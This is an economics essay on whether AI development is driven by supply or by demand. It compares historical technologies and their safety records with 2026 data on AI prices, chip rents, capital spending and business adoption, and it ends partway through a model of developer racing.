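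Britain never introduced regular state inspection of factory boilers, but its safety record improved greatly. By 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year there, compared with 383 in the United States. Leveson credits enforcement of higher standards. Private inspectors and insurers probably did much of the enforcing, since Bartrip reports that factory owners often bought a small insurance policy just to get a cheap inspection.

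### Exploding steamboats

High-pressure engines also powered passenger steamboats on American rivers. They suited the western rivers, where fuel was plentiful but capital and skilled workers were scarce. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

Most explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that crews kept making steam during stops to avoid losing time rebuilding pressure. But the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, which stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Crews knew that low water was dangerous but didn't understand why. One popular theory was that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then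 exploded.

The federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers disproved the hydrogen theory and blew up boilers in a quarry. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it. A government summary followed in 1849, with 10,000 copies printed. In this case, accidents prompted the science, which came decades after the product.

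Several states passed inspection laws, beginning with Alabama in 1826. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws were almost useless because each applied only to travel within its own state. Congress acted in 1838, after an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati. Its law barred inspectors from having a financial interest in making boilers but gave them no criteria for judging one. Boat owners paid inspectors $5 for each inspection, and the inspections were often careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which should have made it easier to sue. Few people did, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

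In 1852, the U.S. Congress passed a second, much stricter law. It capped a boiler's working pressure at 110 psi. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so that crews could not tamper with it. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Officials had to withhold a passenger steamer's papers until the boat complied.

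Langlois and colleagues tested both laws with data on steamboat explosions and travel on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The 1838 law had no measurable effect and the 1852 law did, but safety was already improving before 1852. Between 1825 and 1851, the distance people travelled by steamboat each year grew about 36-fold. Their figures imply that yearly deaths from explosions rose from about 30 to 150, so the risk per mile fell by 86%, although single years varied a lot.

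Some of this improvement came from better equipment that no federal law required. The "doctor pump", which could supply water while the boat was stopped, came into wide use shortly before 1852. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the second law. Over the next eight years, explosions per mile were on average 63% below that projection. The gap shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860, which suggests that part of the law's effect was to speed up improvements that were already coming.

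Passengers were the customers, but they could not judge whether a boiler was safe. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped to defeat an early safety bill, said he always asked before boarding whether the machinery was in good order, though an owner had little reason to say it wasn't. Some owners wanted stricter rules, and those in the West asked the government to license engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have removed a competitive disadvantage, because an owner who hired a qualified engineer had higher costs than a rival who didn't.

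### The railway mania

British investors in the 1840s built far more railway than passengers and freight could pay for. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that practically all the money came from private sources, mostly individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Parliament's only essential role was to let companies force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846 and 8 in 1850.

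Construction lagged behind approval. Spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the whole national budget was about £50 million. It was still high in 1850, after share prices had collapsed, because companies would rather finish a line for a small return than abandon it for none. Charlotte Brontë's shares, originally priced at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20.

Odlyzko argues that investors in the 1840s could have known better, because reliable figures showed that demand would not produce the expected profits. But an earlier boom in the 1830s had also collapsed, and many of its railways later succeeded, so investors had some evidence that sceptics could be wrong. They relied on it too much. This was supply push based on expected demand, much like building AI data centres ahead of orders.

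The railways were useful, and demand for travel kept growing after the crash, but investors had built many of them in the wrong places. Odlyzko (2016) discusses research by Mark Casson, who found that a network 25% to 35% smaller and cheaper could have replaced the one Britain had in 1914. Odlyzko blames much of the waste on mistaken ideas about demand in the 1830s and 1840s.

Overbuilding did not make railways unusually dangerous for passengers. Between 1863 and 1868, 244 railway passengers died in the United Kingdom, compared with 390 people in boiler explosions. But companies were slow to adopt safety devices. Government inspectors spent years recommending brakes that worked on every carriage and signals that kept trains a safe distance apart, but many companies objected to the cost. In June 1889, part of an excursion train ran backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit another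 train. About 80 people died, many of them children. Within three months, Parliament made the brakes and signalling compulsory for passenger trains.

American railway workers waited a long time for similar protection. They had to stand between wagons to join them, and many lost fingers, hands or their lives. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873, but Congress did not require automatic couplers until 1893, and it gave companies several more years to install them. In 1900, about ten employees still died on American railways for every passenger killed.

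### Electricity and the redesign of factories

New York financiers backed Thomas Edison's electric lighting company in 1878, a year before he had a practical lamp. They knew there was a market for lighting because people already paid for gas light. *How did the General Purpose Technology 'Electricity' contribute to the Second Industrial Revolution* (van der Kooij, 2016) notes that Edison based his distribution system on the one for gas.

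Factories were much slower to benefit. The economist Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which History News Network summarises. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity had made business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine at the same speed through belts and shafts. Owners stacked machines on several floors around the engine, so its position determined how work moved through the building.

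Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but left the factory layout unchanged. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order the work required, build on one floor and switch off whatever they weren't using. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the change from shafts and belts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930. Devine found that the change saved energy, but the higher output from the same capital and labour mattered more.

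Factory owners had good reason to wait, because their old buildings still worked and a new layout was expensive. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* connects this slow spread of electricity with a surge in productivity in the 1920s, when productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of American manufacturing industries.

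Power stations built for evening lighting had spare capacity during the day, so their owners looked for daytime customers such as factories and trams. Supply came first, and sellers then helped to create demand. The slow start in factories therefore did not prove that they had no use for electricity, and slow gains from AI would be equally weak evidence against later demand.

The argument over electrical safety resembled the one over steam. Edison, whose company sold a low-voltage system, said that high-voltage electricity was too dangerous for the public. Elihu Thomson, another inventor, agreed that it was dangerous but wanted to add safety devices instead of abandoning it. He argued that the companies best at making these devices would have a commercial advantage. Leveson considers Thomson's approach more practical.

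Accidents and insurers helped change wiring practice. In October 1889 a lineman died on overhead wires in front of a crowd in Manhattan, and the city soon began to cut down unsafe wires. Electrical fires cost insurance companies money, and unlike most people who bought electric light, insurers could afford experts to check the wiring. They supported a testing laboratory from 1894 and a national wiring code from 1897.

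### Computing and its buyers

The American electronics companies Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, in 1958 and 1959, largely with their own money. Early chips were too expensive for most commercial products, but missiles and spacecraft needed electronics that were small, light and reliable. The American government bought nearly all of the country's output in 1962. By 1968 its share was a little over a third, and the average price of a chip had fallen from about $50 to just over $2.

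Companies therefore supplied the invention, while military purchases funded much of the early production that made it cheap. The military also cared about reliability, because nobody could repair a missile's computer in flight. Unlike steamboat passengers, it had the experts to test components and the purchasing power to insist on improvements.

Commercial buyers had a more complicated influence. *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) studies mainframes, the large computers businesses used for administration, and personal computers (PCs). Both met an existing need, since office work was expensive and companies wanted to automate it. In each case, buyers, software writers and manufacturers gained by choosing the same type of machine, because more users attracted more software, which attracted more users.

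The shared standard eventually limited buyers' choices. IBM controlled the standard for mainframes, and Microsoft later controlled the one for PCs. Bresnahan and Yin argue that each company became a bottleneck because it wanted everyone to keep investing in its products and had little incentive to risk a new direction. Customers looked for alternatives, but a new competitor could not easily persuade all of them and their software suppliers to switch at the same time.

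Change came from buyers with different needs. Smaller computers first served customers whom IBM's mainframes did not suit, such as engineers and scientists. These machines improved until they could also do the work of mainframes, which gave IBM's original customers an alternative. PC development at first responded very well to what users wanted, but it slowed after Microsoft became dominant. In 2010 Bresnahan and Yin expected that products for ordinary consumers might eventually provide competition.

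This history supports the customer view, but buyers who steer a young technology can lose much of their influence once they depend on one supplier. If AI customers build their working methods around one developer's models, they may find it hard to leave over a safety problem, even if they were free to choose at the start. Bresnahan and Yin do not discuss safety, so this last point is an inference.

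Taalbi (2017) studied innovation in Swedish information technology from 1950 to 2013 and found that a closely connected group of industries drove it through both opportunities and problems. Taalbi describes the result as a series of "development blocks", groups of innovations that depend on one another. For example, a better processor creates an opportunity for a robot maker, but also a problem if the robot's sensors are too slow to keep up. This pattern is closer to the feedback account than to push or pull alone.

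Computers could also be dangerous to people who had not chosen them. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine that hospitals bought to treat cancer patients. Its designers removed the usual hardware safety devices because they trusted the software to do the same job. Leveson counts seven accidents in which patients received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, after which the company added hardware protection.

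### Nuclear plants at a fixed price

The American government paid for the early development of nuclear reactors, mainly for weapons and submarines. Manufacturers then tried to create a civilian market. In December 1963 a New Jersey electricity company ordered the Oyster Creek plant from General Electric at a fixed price that made it look cheaper than coal. Over the next few years, General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on similar terms, hoping that costs would fall as they gained experience. They lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these plants.

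Electricity companies did need new plants, because American electricity use was doubling about every ten years. But they could have built more coal plants, which they already knew how to run. The low prices persuaded many companies that nuclear power was ready. They ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, mostly under contracts that made them pay for cost overruns. Many of these reactors were several times larger than any then in operation.

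Regulators tightened the safety rules while companies were still building reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission issued stricter requirements for emergency cooling in 1971 and 1973. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led to new fire rules, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to many more changes. Changing a reactor during construction costs much more than changing its design beforehand. Growth in electricity use also slowed, interest rates rose, and companies eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors.

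Supplier push caused reactor orders to run ahead of both experience and demand, but it did not lead to many deaths. Nobody is known to have died from radiation in an accident at an American commercial power reactor. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to be the main reason for this record, because a federal law has capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident since 1957. Other possible reasons are that reactors had a specialised regulator from the start and that the public already associated nuclear technology with bombs.

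### Which cases had worse safety

| Case | Who paid first | Did capacity run ahead of use? | Who was most exposed | What improved safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in British mines and factories | Mine owners | No | Workers and neighbours | Private inspection and insurance |
| American steamboats | Boat owners | No clear sign of it | Passengers and crew | Better equipment, then the 1852 law |
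| British railways | Private investors | Yes, after the 1840s boom | Passengers and workers | State inspection, then compulsory brakes and signals |
| Electricity | Investors, then lighting customers | Yes, especially by day | Linemen and people in wired buildings | Safety devices, city action and insurers' codes |
| Computing | Chipmakers, then military buyers | Not for early chips | People affected by buyers' systems | Military testing, and redesign after accidents |
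| American nuclear power | Government, then manufacturers selling at a loss | Yes | Workers and neighbours | Federal rules, often after orders |

Supply-driven technologies did not have worse safety records in these cases. High-pressure steam met a strong demand for power, and it killed thousands of people. Nuclear power was the technology most clearly driven by supply, and its American safety record was much better. But the push from suppliers may have delayed safety work. Manufacturers sold large reactors before anyone had operated one, so regulators had to make expensive corrections later.

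Who was harmed explains more about how soon protection came. British boilers are the best evidence, because trains, ships and factories used similar ones. Parliament acted early to protect people on trains and passenger ships but left out factory boilers, whose victims were mostly working-class. American railway workers also waited a long time for protection, although they died far more often than passengers.

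The size of each accident also seems to have mattered. Explosions of British factory boilers killed about 71 people a year in the 1860s, and American steamboat explosions killed about 78 a year between 1816 and 1848. But the average steamboat explosion killed 11 people, and the average factory explosion killed 1.5. Congress responded to a few large disasters, while Parliament faced hundreds of small ones. The countries and periods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

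Another reason governments protected passengers first may be that ships were easier to regulate. A passenger steamer needed official papers, which the government could refuse, and it stopped at ports where inspectors could find it. Britain also had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers in factories, hotels and other buildings, and nobody had a list of them. Frontier AI is more like steamboats in this respect, since there are only a few developers to inspect, although their models end up in as many places as factory boilers did.

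If the pattern holds for AI, developers will fix faults that hurt many paying users at once before they fix faults that hurt scattered strangers, whether supply or demand drives the industry. Watt's experience also suggests that one cautious company can delay a dangerous product only while it can keep competitors out of the market.

Six cases cannot establish any of this. There are about as many possible explanations as cases, and wealth, politics and the quality of engineering changed at the same time. Early accident records are also incomplete. A different list could give a different answer, and Bekar and colleagues would include the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship among general-purpose technologies. The selection is also weighted towards sudden accidents, which leave physical evidence and a clear date. Asbestos took decades to make people ill, and a history of similar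 products would include much more harm that neither customers nor regulators could see.

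## What AI spending, prices and adoption show

AI's own prices and quantities allow a more direct test of what drives it than past technologies do. If the quantity sold rises while the price falls, the supply curve has shifted further than the demand curve, because sellers would now offer more at the old price than buyers want. If the price rises along with the quantity, the demand curve has shifted further.

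AI needs two of these tests, one for model output and one for the chips that run the models. The two tests gave opposite results in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged while chip rents rose.

### The price of model output

A fair test must compare output of the same quality, since customers will pay more for a better model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* makes this comparison with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can buy access to models from most developers. Between February 2024 and October 2026, use on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion. The price of same-quality output fell by about 70% a year, so supply shifted further than demand.

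Other estimates of the fall are larger. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given score on standard AI tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the total fall at roughly a thousandfold. Test scores may exaggerate the fall, though. Developers make many cheap models by training a small model to imitate a large one, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that such models tend to do unusually well on tests.

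Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model on OpenRouter. Prices of closed models, which only their developers can modify or license, changed in fewer than 5% of months. Prices fell because new models offered the same quality for less. Open models, which anyone can download and run, now cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, according to Demirer and colleagues. These findings fit the supply view, though developers may have looked for cheaper methods because they expected customers to want cheaper models.

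The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but flagship prices showed almost no trend. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost about 31 times as much as others on average. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) says the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat, even though a given level of quality became cheaper. Customers must therefore have kept moving to better models.

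In 2026, however, many businesses switched to simpler models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, uses data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The average price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80%, but the share of customers' use that went to frontier models also fell, from 53% to 45% in about a month. The fall in the average price therefore reflects both price cuts and a change in what customers bought.

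### How much of the growth came from lower prices

Paid use of large models rose by 79% in November 2026 while the average price fell by 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose by only 8%. We can separate the effect of the lower price from a shift in demand with a simple formula:

use = D ÷ price^e

D is the strength of demand, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If e is 1, halving the price doubles use and leaves spending unchanged, so spending grows only when D rises. In that case, demand grew by about 8% in November, and the lower price accounts for the rest of the growth in use. If e is only 0.06, demand grew by about 74%, and the lower price accounts for almost none of the growth in use.

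Researchers have published estimates close to both values. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the Demirer study, estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1. *State of AI* (2026) found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But the second figure comes from comparing different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't show what happens when the price of one model falls. The estimate near 1 is a better guide, and it implies that most of November's growth was movement along the demand curve.

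This also weakens a popular defence of AI investment, the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, William Stanley Jevons observed that using coal more efficiently led people to use more of it. AI use has surged in the same way, but investors need revenue, and with an elasticity near 1, lower prices add very little of it.

However, one month is weak evidence. EconoTimes reports that spending grew 40% in October but does not name its source. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports growth of 1.65% for the same month, based on Ramp's data. The two datasets presumably cover different customers, but use grew faster than spending in both.

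Prices may also be low because sellers are willing to lose money. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that developers who charge software companies a flat price per token are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. A subsidy moves the supply curve outwards, as a technical advance does. It also counts as push, because the seller's funders pay for it, but it lasts only as long as they keep paying.

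### The price of rented chips

Changing quality is less of a problem with chips, because an Nvidia B200 is the same product from one month to the next. Its rental price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour over three months, according to the Chinese news report *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (CFi.CN, 2026). EconoTimes reported that rental prices for two older chips, the A100 and H100, also rose in November. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Price and quantity both rose, so demand for chips shifted further than supply.

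Token prices and chip rents can move in opposite directions because chips produce more tokens as models become more efficient:

earnings per chip-hour = tokens produced per hour × price per token

Suppose a chip produces 2 million tokens an hour, which sell for $3 per million, so it earns $6 an hour. A new model of the same quality needs only a third of the computing per token, so the chip can now produce 6 million tokens an hour. If competition halves the token price to $1.50 per million, the chip earns $9 an hour, which makes it 50% more valuable even though tokens are cheaper.

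Research also keeps rents up, because investors' money can pay for training the next model even when tokens get cheaper.

Phillips instead takes the gap as a sign that providing AI costs more than companies can charge for it, and that the shortfall is growing. The two prices alone can't show this, because they don't account for how many tokens each chip produces. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was several times its cost of serving customers. But the gap will reduce developers' margins if rents keep rising and models stop becoming more efficient.

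The shortage of chips may have begun to ease in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI start-ups committed to more than they could use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic handed back chips and that SpaceX cut the rent by nearly 30% on its chips from the Blackwell family, which includes the B200.

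New American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may explain part of this, because they left more chips for everyone else. CFi.CN describes the effect as a small, one-off fall in an otherwise firm market. If rents continue to fall after other customers have rented those chips, the case for a demand-driven shortage will be much weaker.

### Capital expenditure and the autumn cuts

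Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how their spending plans for the year changed. Some plans are ranges, so the changes below use their midpoints. Microsoft's January figure was an estimate.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of October | Change since January | Change since July |
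|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Up $20 billion | None |
| Google | $195–205 billion | Up $20 billion | None |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Up $15 billion | Up $2.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Up about $30 billion | Down $5 billion |
| All four | $720–740 billion | Up about $85 billion | Down $2.5 billion |

Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5% of US GDP in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Much of the money is spent on imported equipment, so the 2.5% does not measure how much AI adds to GDP.

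Business investment in software, by contrast, has stayed on its old trend. This suggests that AI infrastructure has grown faster than its use, since companies rebuilding their systems around AI might be expected to invest more in software. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that pays for AI by the token usually records the spending as a running cost rather than an investment.

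Some forecasts fell in autumn 2026. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said data-centre spending through 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of $7 trillion, Thoelcke reports. *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) reports that hundreds of billions of dollars in spending could be delayed, and also describes construction delays and shortages of power and permits. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

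A cut caused by a missing power connection is weak evidence about demand. Microsoft's cut was also tiny compared with the increases earlier in the year, and not everyone lowered their forecasts. TrendForce, a market research firm, raised its estimate of 2027 spending growth at nine American and Chinese companies from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That would take their combined spending above $1.5 trillion.

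### Who pays for the construction

Cloud companies used to fund their data centres comfortably from their profits, but this is becoming harder. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that construction will use up almost all the cash that the largest cloud companies' businesses bring in. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies in the table had $62 billion left after capital expenditure over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter.

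They have also promised a great deal of future spending. Google alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings once they are finished.

Among cloud companies, Oracle has $664 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and CoreWeave has about $132 billion. But many of the largest buyers are AI developers such as Anthropic, which has committed to spend far more on computing than its own customers have contracted to pay it. The cloud companies' orders may therefore depend on developers' forecasts of future sales.

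Lenders seem to make the same distinction between present and expected demand. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% interest on 96% of its debt because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Investors in its ordinary bonds, which fund the next round of data centres, want 15% to 16%. If a default wiped out a bond entirely, the difference would compensate investors for an extra 7% to 8% chance of default each year. Investors also want compensation for the uncertainty itself, so they may think default is less likely than this.

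Suppliers have also helped to fund purchases of their own products. According to CFi.CN, Nvidia has offered guarantees of up to $118 billion to support cloud customers and keep its sales going. Nvidia has to pay if the customers can't. Some sales might not have happened without this help, so chip sales may overstate what buyers would have bought at their own risk. This is a fairly clear case of supply push, because the seller takes on part of the buyer's risk to make the sale.

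Nvidia also rents computing from IREN, a data-centre company. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Nvidia pays about $18 million a year per megawatt, compared with the $9.7 million that Microsoft pays IREN. The contracts may cover different equipment, and the Nvidia figure counts only the power used by computers, so the gap doesn't prove that Nvidia is overpaying to help a customer.

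### How much revenue a data centre needs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. To break even, its owner must recover that cost, earn a return on it and pay to run the site. If the chips last n years and investors want a yearly return r, the revenue needed each year is:

revenue = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + running costs

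Suppose everything lasts five years, investors want 10%, and power and staff cost $1 billion a year. The $50 billion then requires $13.2 billion a year, and running costs bring the total to $14.2 billion. The running cost and the return are assumptions for this example. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumptions | Revenue needed per gigawatt each year |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts five years, no return | $11.0 billion |
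| Everything lasts five years, 10% return | $14.2 billion |
| Everything lasts five years, 15% return | $15.9 billion |
| Everything lasts three years, 10% return | $21.1 billion |
| 65% lasts five years and 35% lasts twenty, 10% return | $11.6 billion |

The last row uses Google's recent split of technical spending between servers and data-centre buildings. Google expects its servers to last six years, so assuming five is slightly cautious.

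Whether a data centre earns enough depends on the length of its contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave earns about $40 billion a year per gigawatt on contracts of three to six months, nearly three times the amount required in the second row. Five-year contracts pay between $9.7 billion and $18.7 billion a year per gigawatt. The lowest-paying contracts would not recover Huang's building cost even if the investment earned no return, although Cape Fear Advisors uses construction costs that start at about $43 billion.

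Short contracts pay so well because chips are scarce now. At current rents, an owner can recover the price of the chips in about nine months, according to CFi.CN. The owner takes the risk that rents will fall before then. With a five-year contract, the customer takes on more of that risk in return for a lower price.

The same calculation applies to the whole boom. The four companies in the earlier table plan to spend a total of about $730 billion in 2026, enough for 14.6 gigawatts of capacity at Huang's price. On the second row's assumptions, that capacity would have to bring in about $207 billion a year for five years. If AI developers rented all of it and spent half their revenue on computing, customers would have to pay them about $414 billion a year. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion.

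This overstates the problem in one way, since some of the money pays for Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud services and advertising systems. But it covers only one year of construction. If the companies spent the same amount every year, they would have five generations of equipment in use at once and would need just over $1 trillion a year in revenue. AI revenue has grown quickly enough to make that conceivable, but present sales do not come close to justifying the investment, so the companies are relying on expected demand.

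### How widely businesses use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing companies do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

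Ramp's figure is much higher, with 56.8% of its customers paying for AI in October. Ramp measures payments, which are better evidence of demand than survey answers, but its customers may not be typical of American businesses.

Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, finds that the top 1% of these companies spend a median of $10,200 per employee on AI each month, while the median company spends $16.32, less than the price of one standard ChatGPT subscription. The top 1% provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Most of these top spenders are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, so much of this demand also depends on investors' willingness to fund new companies.

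Low use and small profits do not show that suppliers are pushing AI on unwilling buyers, because a company that adopts AI may need time to change its working methods, as factories did when they adopted electric motors. If users are still learning, they should find new uses and keep paying after any outside pressure or subsidy ends, whereas use should fall if sellers or managers are creating the demand.

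The best sign of learning in Ramp's data is the growth in customer support's share of AI spending. Between June and October, it rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. McKinsey's flat profit figure is less encouraging, because learning should eventually raise it. But the figure could stay flat for a while if new adopters, who have had little time to learn, keep joining the sample.

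### Compulsory, bundled and free use

Some managers have pushed their staff to use AI. Roytburg describes a fashion for "tokenmaxxing" in spring 2026, when companies displayed how many tokens their employees used. Huang, whose company sells the chips that produce tokens, said that an engineer paid $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

Token counts measured under such pressure are poor evidence that employees find AI useful, because employees can climb a leaderboard by giving the AI more work. Amazon and Meta removed their leaderboards in May. Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, and by September some companies had set cheaper models as the default for their staff.

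Demand held up after this change, at least among Ramp's customers. The top 1% cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but total AI spending reached a new high in October. This test is imprecise because Ramp's data do not identify which companies had pressed their staff to use AI, but it suggests that compulsion was not the main source of business demand.

Employees still start most of the work that AI does for businesses. If AI agents ran constantly on their own, about a seventh of their use would fall on a Sunday. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) found that Sunday's share was 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025 and almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. People are using AI as part of their jobs, though the pattern can't show whether they chose to.

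Software companies can also increase AI use by adding it to products people already have, as Google does with its search summaries. A survey may count an employee who uses such a feature as an AI user, even if the employer would never have bought it separately. The price of a bundle doesn't show how much the buyer values the AI in it.

The AI assistant Copilot gives its subscribers a monthly allowance of requests and lets them pay for more, according to the Toulouse School of Economics. Requests within the allowance are weak evidence of demand, but anyone who pays for more values the next request at its price or higher. Sales of extra requests would therefore be better evidence of demand than the number of people who have access to an AI feature.

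The gap between use and payment is largest for free chatbots. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 40% to 50% of its inference compute in 2025 to serve people who paid nothing, at a cost of about $4 billion. Their use shows only that these people want ChatGPT when it is free.

### Push and pull in each part of the industry

Research depends most on money that arrives before sales. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5. The company earned about $2 billion, after the cost of running its models, in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. The comparison is rough because some of that research will also help later models.

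Customers still influence the pace of research by how quickly they switch models. On OpenRouter, a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of what it loses. The half-life is nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, while in translation there is no decline. Programmers therefore give developers a much stronger reason to keep improving their models than people who want translations do. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, so large companies with long contracts probably respond more slowly.

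Infrastructure spending depends on both present and expected demand. Developers were short of chips for most of 2026, but the companies building data centres commit money years before final sales. The biggest builders rarely cite the prospect of superhuman AI as a reason for this spending. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's comments on their third-quarter results. Amazon instead forecast that its cloud business would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. However, executives have good reason to talk to shareholders about sales, and Anthropic says in its S-1 that it is developing its own data centres partly to get enough computing power for frontier models.

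Consumer products show the most supply push, since sellers give so many of them away. Meta says its Muse AI is expensive to run and will become profitable only after costs fall and revenue grows. OpenAI has started showing ads to some ChatGPT users, and Sevilla and colleagues think these ads could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. Some of the demand would then come from advertisers, who would be paying for users' attention rather than for better answers.

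The evidence that demand drives development is strongest for business products, but mainly in programming. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, though their spending has fallen since the summer while their use has grown. Customer support is growing faster, but Kharazian expects it to rely on cheap, fast models. If so, businesses could find many more uses for AI without giving developers much more reason to build a better frontier model.

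## Whether supply-driven development intensifies racing

Plentiful capital probably makes AI developers race harder, mainly because it pays for more competitors and because investors hope for a prize that does not depend on current customers. Giving more money to the same developers brings advanced AI closer, but it can make the result safer or more dangerous, depending on how many developers there are. None of the models behind these conclusions tests supply-driven development directly.

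### How competition takes resources from safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that moves resources from safety to speed becomes more likely to reach AGI first, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe if it does. Much of that harm falls on its rivals. As the number of firms grows, each one is less likely to win, so its own safety work is less likely to matter. The gain from extra speed also shrinks, but more slowly, because there are more rivals to overtake. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms therefore raises both total speed and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives.

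A simplified example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, reproduces this pattern. Suppose n firms each have resources R and spend a share x of them on speed. To keep the arithmetic short, x is also the chance of catastrophe if that firm wins. A safe winner gets V, and a catastrophe costs every firm D. When someone reaches AGI, a typical firm can expect:

(1 − x)V ÷ n − xD

A firm's speed, R × x, is its yearly rate of reaching AGI, and r is the interest rate at which it discounts the future. The race is then worth this much to the firm:

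[own speed × ((1 − x)V − xD) − rivals' speed × rivals' x × D] ÷ (r + total speed)

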